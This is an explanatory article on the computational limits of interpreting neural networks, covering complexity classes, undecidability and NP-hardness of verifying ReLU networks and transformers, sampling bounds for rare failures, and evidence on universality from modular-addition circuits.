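# Computational limits on interpreting neural networks: the time and information that full understanding needs

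## What is full understanding of a network, and how is its cost counted?

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Its computational limits are bounds on the time and information this study requires, whether a person or a machine does it. Research on these limits combines interpretability, a young branch of machine learning, with computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

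### A network in full view

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define a simple kind, the multilayer perceptron. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Each layer of a multilayer perceptron multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. With $L$ hidden layers and ReLU throughout, the network is

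$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big).$$

The final multiplication has no ReLU after it. Each entry that a layer computes is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. One run of the formula on one input is a forward pass. If every layer has width $n$, a forward pass takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer. The running time of a whole analysis is often measured in forward passes. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps until the network does well on its training examples.

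Seeing all the weights of a network can do little to help someone understand it, even when the network is very small. Suppose a network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and three hidden neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. Its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$, and each of its nine weights is 1, −1 or 0. On the inputs 7 and 2, the hidden neurons take the values 5, 2 and 0, and the output is 7. On 3 and 5, they take the values 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Somebody could check the arithmetic of a thousand such runs without noticing that the network always outputs the larger input. A proof of this needs no more forward passes, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$ always equals $b$, and adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ raises that to $a$ exactly when $a$ is larger.

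Knowing a fact does not mean knowing all its consequences. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, opens with Alan Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. A network's weights determine everything it will do, but in practice hardly anyone can work out that behaviour from them, because nobody wrote the weights by hand. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He can generate mathematics problems at random and observe that the language model GPT-5.6 solves them at a high rate, but he can only find that rate by running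 the model and counting, not by analysing how it works.

### What counts as understanding

Whether somebody understands a network depends on which questions they must answer, how accurately, and who or what does the answering.

Questions about a single input are the easiest, since one forward pass gives the network's output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the term "local" for explanations of individual predictions. "Global" explanations concern the model's overall behaviour. Global questions differ in strength. One can ask how often the network gives a certain answer on random inputs, or whether it ever gives that answer, and a method that answers the first question may be useless for the second.

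Full understanding of a network is an explanation that accounts for all of its behaviour to a stated accuracy, whether or not a human can read it. The accuracy must be stated because a vague account of everything is easy to produce. *AlgZoo*, a study of very small trained networks by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies two standards to explanations of a network's performance. The more practical one compares the squared error of an estimate with the computing time it took. The stricter one, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation relies on (checking that one weight is positive counts as one bit, for example) and whatever is still surprising about the network's performance after the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Training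 picked these weights out of a great many alternatives, and a full explanation should not need more coincidence than that selection can account for. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but despite substantial effort it does not fully understand one with 432.

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal computations, as the translation of those computations into "human-understandable algorithms". They add that most current research covers only fragments of that goal, such as locating one feature (a property that the network encodes in its neurons) or one circuit (the components behind one behaviour). Even these partial explanations can be hard to judge. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites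 a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seeks "full, algorithmic understanding" of networks, which its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts with the partial, human understanding that nearly all other interpretability research seeks. In algorithmic understanding, an algorithm receives the network and an explanation in some formal language, and uses both to answer questions about the network's behaviour. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC does not require explanations that people can understand because it believes that networks in general contain mathematical structure far too complex for a person to take in whole.

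Leaving out the human reader is the right choice for a study of limits. If no algorithm can answer a question in the available time, a person with a computer can't either, whereas a limit on what people can follow might depend more on people than on networks. Still, one may doubt that this counts as understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation helps its listener comprehend the phenomenon, and ARC concedes in *AlgZoo* that its approach is perhaps not "interpretability".

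### Four costs

An explanation takes time to find and time to use. Its length is the number of bits needed to write it down. Finding or using it may also take samples or queries, which are runs of the network on inputs drawn at random or chosen on purpose. An observer who can run a network but cannot read its weights can learn about it only through queries.

Checking a network on every possible input combination takes exponentially longer as the number of binary inputs grows. A network with 100 binary inputs has $2^{100}$ possible combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that made $10^{18}$ forward passes a second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. A machine a thousand times faster would need about 40 years, but ten more binary inputs would raise that to about 41,000 years.

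The weights of this network are already an explanation of a sort. They take no work to find and are no longer than the network itself, but using them to compute the exact fraction of inputs that give "yes" by brute force, running the network on every input, would take 40,000 years. A table of all the outputs would answer any question about one input with a single look-up, but it would be $2^{100}$ bits long. Writing down only the fraction would take about 100 bits, and using it would take no time, but brute force is still the only general way to find it, and it answers only one question. Alignment Research Center researchers ran into this loophole when they first tried to state what a good explanation must do. They closed it by requiring the explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

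The same work describes a circuit of logic gates with 100 binary inputs, only ten of which affect the output. Anyone who knows which ten can compute the exact average output in 1,024 runs. This explanation is a few bits long and takes little computation to use, so nearly all the work may lie in finding it. The search is easy if the other 90 inputs are not connected to the rest of the circuit, but it could be very long if their effects cancel for some complicated reason deep inside it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was.

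### The vocabulary of complexity

The figure of forty thousand years applies to one problem size. Complexity theory studies how the running time grows as the size $n$ increases. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$, and in exponential time if the number grows like $2^n$. At $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Theorists treat polynomial time as efficient and exponential time as hopeless. Aaronson admits that this rule can mislead, since an algorithm with $1.00000001^n$ steps would be much faster in practice than one with $n^{10000}$, but the rule has matched experience often enough that theorists are comfortable with it.

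P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the evidence is to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which can take a long search to solve but is easy to check once finished. "Does some input make this network answer yes?" is in NP, because one forward pass on such an input confirms the answer. coNP is the class in which every "no" has evidence that can be checked this quickly. "Does this network answer no on every input?" is in coNP, because a single counterexample shows that it does not. Similarly, one failure disproves the claim that a network never fails, but there may be no comparably short proof that the claim is true.

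A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second gives a fast method for the first. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered that every problem in NP reduces to certain problems in NP, called NP-complete. To show that a question about networks is hard, theorists usually reduce a known NP-complete problem to it. Such a result rules out a fast method only if P and NP differ. Nobody has proved that they do, although, as Aaronson reports, essentially all complexity theorists work on that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that P is, however, provably different from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Its example of a problem in EXP but outside P is whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an $n \times n$ board.

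The standard measure of running time is the worst case, the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any input of a given size. When an algorithm analyses networks, its input is itself a network, so a worst-case theorem is about the hardest network of that size, which training might never produce. An average-case guarantee holds on average over networks from a stated distribution, which is different from an average over the inputs to one network. Wu and colleagues use both kinds of average. They estimate one network's average output over random inputs, and they prove that their error is small on average over networks with random weights. Networks have random weights before training begins, so the proof does not cover trained networks.

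The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million ones has very low Kolmogorov complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list it among their measures of an explanation's simplicity, alongside description length, which is the size of the explanation as written. Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time. For the network with 100 binary inputs, the table of all $2^{100}$ outputs has a Kolmogorov complexity hardly greater than the size of the network, because a short program can hold the weights and run every input in turn, even though it would still be running in 40,000 years.

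### What sampling can and cannot find out

Random sampling can estimate a network's average output with much less computation than checking every input. One draws $N$ inputs at random, runs the network on each and takes the mean. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so an error of order $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs when the outputs vary by about one unit. Alignment Research Center researchers give the example of a yes-or-no function whose average looks as if it should be 0.5 but is really 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so a network with 1,000 binary inputs needs no more samples than one with 100. Each further decimal place of precision multiplies the number of runs by 100.

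Sampling is weakest on rare events. If a network fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/N$, so $N$ runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that zero events in a trial do not show that a treatment is harmless. For the network with 100 binary inputs, a million runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of three in a million, which would be nearly $4 \times 10^{24}$ failing inputs. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so it does not apply when someone deliberately searches for an input that fails.

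An explanation can do far better than sampling on such events. In an illustration from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a catastrophe occurs only when three conditions hold together, each with a chance of one in a million, and an analysis of the network's structure has shown that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to measure it, while estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying takes about three million. Real networks will rarely break down into independent conditions this cleanly, and the example assumes that somebody has already found the structure. Sampling is the natural baseline for algorithmic understanding because it needs no explanation. ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

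### Two senses of universality

"Universality" has two meanings in this subject, with opposite implications for how much work full understanding takes. Computational universality is the ability of a class of networks or machines to carry out any computation, given enough size, memory or steps. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly to their own earlier results, are universal in this sense, so a method for fully understanding every one of them would also have to handle every computer program. The universality hypothesis is the empirical claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and algorithms. If it is true, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka suggest, researchers may be able to apply what they learn from toy models to the largest ones, and would not have to repeat all the work for each new network.

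## If networks can compute anything, what can no general method find out?

### Networks that can run any program

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol over it and moves one place left or right. A class of networks is computationally universal, or Turing-complete, if for every Turing machine some network in the class gives the same output on every input for which the machine eventually stops. Multilayer perceptrons are not Turing-complete, because each has a fixed number of inputs and finishes at its last layer, while a Turing machine accepts inputs of any length and may need any number of steps.

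A recurrent network can run for as long as necessary, because it applies the same weights repeatedly. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete if their neurons can hold fractions of unlimited precision. The idea is to store a whole stack of bits (a pile that changes only at the top) in a single neuron. If the bits from the top down are $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the neuron holds

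$$q = \frac{2s_1+1}{4} + \frac{2s_2+1}{4^2} + \cdots$$

The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(4q-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4q-3)$ gives the top bit exactly, because $q$ is at least 3/4 when that bit is 1 and below 1/2 when it is 0. Replacing $q$ with $q/4 + (2s+1)/4$ pushes a new bit $s$ onto the stack, and replacing it with $4q - (2s_1+1)$ removes the top bit $s_1$. Two stacks can represent a tape, with one stack for each side of the machine's current position, and a fixed number of additional neurons can apply the rule table.

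Each new bit on the stack needs two more binary digits of precision, and real hardware has a fixed number of digits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with $D$ neurons of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with at most $2^{kD}$ states. A finite automaton is a machine with no memory beyond which state it is in. Ten neurons of 16 bits allow about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ states, but no finite automaton, however many states it has, can check whether the brackets match in strings of every length.

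Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) into $n$ lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position use information from other positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares these layers to parallel stages of computation, and so to circuits of logic gates with a fixed depth. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists results that place several versions of the single forward pass inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote. A longer input makes such a circuit wider but no deeper, which limits its ability to carry out long chains of steps that each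 depend on the one before. Theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some problems in P, though nobody has proved it. But one forward pass takes only polynomial time, so it certainly cannot solve chess on an $n \times n$ board.

A model can escape this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. It produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Fortnow (2026) explains in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that a very shallow circuit can work out a Turing machine's next configuration from its current one, so a forward pass can perform one step, and the text can serve as the tape. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) cites a proof that $T$ written steps let a constant-depth transformer simulate any circuit of $T$ logic gates.

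Whether one fixed transformer becomes Turing-complete in this way depends on the assumptions. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, point out that many published constructions need a new transformer for each maximum input length. They prove that a single transformer with finite precision cannot reproduce every Turing machine, even with a chain of thought. Its position signals eventually repeat, and on very long inputs some attention weights become so small that the hardware rounds them to zero. It therefore fails on a long enough sum of the form 1 + 1 + 1 + …, where every extra term changes the answer. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) concludes that one transformer with a fixed number of bits can compute anything computable if the prompt describes the program. The two papers make different assumptions about the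 context window, which is the stretch of text that the model uses at once. In the 2025 paper it grows with the memory that the program needs, while Qiao and colleagues' transformer attends to everything written so far. Qiao and colleagues also get a Turing-complete system when they add an external memory and simple tools, as in an AI agent.

### What the halting theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program $H$ existed, somebody could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $P$ and uses $H$ to check whether $P$ stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, $D$ runs forever, and if it is no, $D$ stops. Given its own text, $D$ would stop exactly when $H$'s answer is no, so $H$ would be wrong about $D$ and therefore cannot exist.

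In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. Suppose, for example, that a general test could tell whether a program answers 1 on every input. To learn whether $P$ stops on an input $x$, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs $P$ on $x$ and then answers 1. The new program answers 1 on every input exactly when $P$ stops on $x$, so the test would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem applies only to behaviour, and it is easy to decide whether a program has more than 100 lines or a network has more than 100 layers.

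These theorems apply to any Turing-complete class of networks. For example, no method can decide, for every recurrent network with unlimited precision, whether it will ever output 1. The theorems do not apply to a finite network that takes a bounded number of steps on a finite set of inputs. Such a network always stops, so running it on every input answers every question about its behaviour. But this can take too long, as with the 40,000 years for 100 binary inputs. The limits for real networks therefore come from theorems about running time.

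### No general shortcut through a long computation

The time hierarchy theorem is the halting theorem's counterpart for programs with a time limit. Its usual form is that a machine with somewhat more than $T \log T$ steps can solve problems that no machine can solve in $T$ steps. So no general method can predict the outcome of every $T$-step program in far fewer than $T$ steps.

The proof again uses a predictor to build a program that the predictor gets wrong. Let $T$ be $2^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of a program's text. Suppose $H$ could predict, in about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, whether any given program will answer yes within $T$ steps when it receives its own text. Then a program $D$ could run $H$ on the text it receives and give the opposite answer. This takes little more than $\sqrt{T}$ steps, which is far fewer than $T$ if $D$ is long enough, and we can make $D$ as long as necessary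 by adding lines that do nothing. Given its own text, $D$ would answer yes exactly when $H$ predicts that it won't, so no such $H$ can exist. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP.

The theorem also applies to a transformer that can run any program described in its prompt. Apart from the slowdown of simulating one machine on another, no method can predict such a model's final answer on every prompt with much less work than letting it write out its steps. Even somebody who understands perfectly how the model reads a program and carries out each instruction may still have to run the program to find out what it does.

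An explanation supplied with the network might still get around this limit, because the time hierarchy theorem concerns a single algorithm for all cases. Fortnow notes that the same style of proof runs into difficulty when an algorithm may use a different program for each input length, which amounts to giving it a string of advice it doesn't have to compute. Nobody has ruled out that polynomial time with such advice is enough for every problem in NEXPTIME, the class whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time, though very few theorists expect this to be true.

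### A logic puzzle written in weights

Questions about all of a network's inputs can be hard even if each forward pass is short. The standard proof uses Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. SAT is NP-complete even if no clause has more than three terms.

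A small ReLU network can represent any such list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ is positive only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, which is the one case where the clause is false. In general, a clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its terms), where "not $x$" counts as $1 - x$. If $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ are the values of the $m$ clauses, the output neuron computes

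$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c_1 + \cdots + c_m - (m-1)\big).$$

This is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Take the three clauses "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "$x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_3$". The network for them simplifies to

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_2 - x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1)\big).$$

The network outputs 1 on the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and 0 on the other six. This is easy to check by hand because there are only three variables. But a fast general method for deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1, even with hundreds of variables and three terms per clause, would also solve SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

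These networks are about as easy to interpret as a network could be, because each hidden neuron stands for one clause and anyone can read the clauses off the weights. Someone who knows every clause may still be unable to tell whether they can all be true together. Unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt, some sets of clauses that cannot all be true together have no short proof of that fact. Small errors matter much less when estimating how often a network outputs 1. If only one input in $2^{100}$ gives 1, zero is an excellent estimate of the average output. The matching sampling principle, which also has a version for universal Turing machines, concerns averages of this kind.

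Inputs to real networks are usually not limited to 0 and 1. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied ReLU networks whose inputs can be any real numbers. They asked whether some input within given linear bounds leads to an output within given linear bounds, and stated that this problem is NP-complete. Their proof needed a small extra network to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that it fails, because an input of $2\varepsilon$ also passes a test that should admit only values within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. They repaired it with

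$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

Sälzer and Lange's proof that the problem is in NP also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs are on and which are off. For any guessed pattern, the network becomes linear, and the standard method of linear programming can settle the question in polynomial time. With $k$ ReLUs there are up to $2^k$ patterns to try, so if $k$ stays below a fixed bound, the problem takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has. Similar reductions show that finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour can be hard.

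### Transformers with inputs of any length

For transformers, the answer depends on how long the input may be and how precise the arithmetic is. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, a transformer that takes in a whole text and accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. The paper proves this undecidable for encoders that have rich enough information about position and use "hardmax" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether tiles from a given set can fill some triangular area, with fixed first and last tiles, so that all neighbours match. No algorithm solves this problem for every set of tiles, and for each set there is an encoder that accepts exactly the texts describing a correct tiling. Whether an encoder accepts any text remains undecidable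 even if the number of bits of precision grows only as the logarithm of the text's length.

Limiting either the length of the text or the number of bits per value makes the problem decidable. With at most $n$ tokens, it is NP-complete if running time is measured against $n$ itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in $n$. With a fixed number of bits per value and position signals that repeat, the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long, so the problem is in NEXPTIME. With a fixed number of bits per value and arbitrary position signals, the problem is still decidable but is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

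Real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight smoothly over positions. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether undecidability extends to this kind of attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that a 2026 proof extended undecidability to softmax encoders that have no position signals and whose precision is finite but has no upper limit.

Bergsträßer and colleagues analysed transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. It is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method exists for these problems, whether or not P = NP. The proof uses transformers that work as counters. Their size grows only polynomially with a parameter $n$, but the shortest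 text they accept has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. The result depends on small design details. If each position can attend only to earlier ones and ties go to the most recent, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard, but if ties always go to the earliest, it falls to NEXPTIME.

At $n = 10$, $2^{2^n}$ is more than $10^{308}$, while Fortnow gives about a million tokens as the typical context window of a leading model, so no real model will ever receive the texts on which the EXPSPACE proof depends. The NP-completeness result for a limited number of tokens is closer to practice and still discouraging. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers are still largely out of reach of formal verification, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few works that attempt it.

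### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026), Wolfram argues that requiring machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of such processes.

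Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the cell $2k - t$ places to the right after $t$ steps is black exactly when the binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd. This happens when every 1 in the binary form of $k$ has a 1 in the same place in $t$, so comparing two 20-bit numbers can replace simulating a million steps. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated to write down, but Wolfram regards it as irreducible, so the length of a rule does not show whether a shortcut exists.

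The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that irreducible programs exist. To conclude that trained networks cannot be understood, we must also show that training produces such programs and that irreducibility prevents the kind of understanding someone wants. Both steps are doubtful. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to predict one run, and we can already predict the result of a forward pass with little computation by running it. Fortnow puts the depth of leading models at about a hundred layers, so any long irreducible computation would have to take place in the chain of thought. Irreducibility also doesn't prevent someone from knowing other things about the process. For example, if a program runs rule 30 for a million steps, discards the result and prints "done", its output is easy to predict.

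Fortnow's main theorem is about models fitted to data from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random key into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. If a model of polynomial size fits these data at least as well as coin tossing would, its distribution must be almost exactly that of coin tosses (under a mild condition on the probabilities it assigns). Such a model treats the data as noise and does not reproduce the complicated process that generated them. This is limited evidence against Wolfram's argument, because the theorem describes only the model's output distribution, and a network could produce even simple noise in a convoluted way.

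Cheng draws a stronger conclusion than Wolfram, arguing that no set of readable rules could fully describe a language model. Cheng reasons that such a set would amount to an expert system, a program of hand-written if-then rules, and that expert systems have always been weaker than language models. But the expert systems that failed contained rules that people had managed to write down from experts' knowledge. Their failure is no evidence about a much larger set of rules that somebody might extract from a trained network.

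### Are trained networks worst cases?

All these hardness theorems are about the worst case, and the networks in their proofs were built for the purpose. Katz and colleagues provide some evidence that trained networks can be easier to analyze. They tested their verification program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and therefore up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, on-off patterns. Reluplex still proved several properties of these networks, for example that they always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. It rarely had to consider both settings of a ReLU, because the bounds in the question usually made one of them impossible or irrelevant. Harder questions took much more time. At one test input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up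 to 0.01 in the inputs would alter the advice, but more than four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. It could prove robustness across all inputs at once only for small networks.

A theorem that trained networks are easier to analyze would need a precise distribution over networks, defined by an architecture, a source of training data, a random starting point and a training procedure. It would also have to show that networks from this distribution almost always have some property that a fast algorithm can exploit. Wu and colleagues' average-case proof does this only for random weights. For trained networks, one candidate property is that only a few ReLUs switch on and off over the inputs of interest, which would make verification fast by Sälzer and Lange's argument. For transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types that cannot encode large counters. They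 add that the evidence is mixed on whether training can find the compact transformers that do encode them.

No such theorem can hold for every training task, unless P = NP. Suppose a network has learned to check whether a proposed school timetable meets a long list of requirements. The network outputs yes for some input exactly when an acceptable timetable exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general. The difficulty comes from the task, so it remains even if nobody has scrambled the network to hide what it does. A theorem about trained networks would therefore have to restrict the tasks as well as the training method, or allow approximate answers.

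## If networks learn the same computations, does understanding one help with the next?

The hardness theorems treat every network as a new problem. If the universality hypothesis is true, someone who has understood one network can reuse part of that work to understand the next.

### Strong and weak universality

Yixuan Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether different networks learn the same representations. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that they do, as a central hypothesis of mechanistic interpretability. Their evidence came from image models. Many of these models have neurons in their early layers that detect curves, or boundaries between fine and coarse texture, and they build these detectors in analogous ways.

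Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, these models share common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. It warns that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

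### When sharing the work pays

Suppose $N$ networks all contain the same $K$ mechanisms. Discovering a mechanism costs $c$, and recognising a known one in a network costs $m$. Studying every network separately costs $NKc$. Discovering each mechanism once and then looking for it in every network costs $Kc + NKm$, which is cheaper when

$$m < c\,\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With two networks, sharing saves work only if recognition takes less than half as much work as discovery. With 100 networks, recognition only has to take less than 99% as much, so it can help even when recognition is only slightly easier. The amount saved still depends on $m$, because the work per network falls from $Kc$ towards $Km$ as $N$ grows. If recognition takes half as much work as discovery, sharing can never save more than half the work.

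Incomplete overlap between networks also limits how much work universality saves. If only a fraction $s$ of each new network's mechanisms are already known, an analyst has to look for all of them and then discover the rest, which takes about $K(m + (1-s)c)$ work. If a tenth of the mechanisms are new each time, the analyst must still do at least a tenth of the work of separate study, even if recognizing the known ones takes no work. Universality is therefore useful only if the overlap is large and known mechanisms are easy to recognize.

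### How a small network adds on a circle

Researchers have tested universality most thoroughly on modular addition, which replaces a sum with its remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through these examples it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

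The network first places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, and $b$ becomes a point in the same way. Call their angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The middle of the network then combines the two points with the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

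These give the point at the sum of the two angles. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the remainder needs no separate step. Finally, the output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c,$$

which reaches 1 only if $c$ is the right answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 away from it, about 2.6.

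Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. When they replaced the outputs with this sum, the network's error on unseen pairs fell by about four fifths. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### One algorithm or several?

Chughtai and colleagues extended this algorithm to groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the 120 ways to reorder five objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$, so that multiplying two operations' matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The proposed algorithm looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$,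 where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random starting points for each. All the networks appeared to use this algorithm, but they differed in which representations they learned and how many. In 50 runs on the reorderings of five objects, most networks learned two of the six non-trivial representations, usually the same two, but some learned different ones or more than two. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

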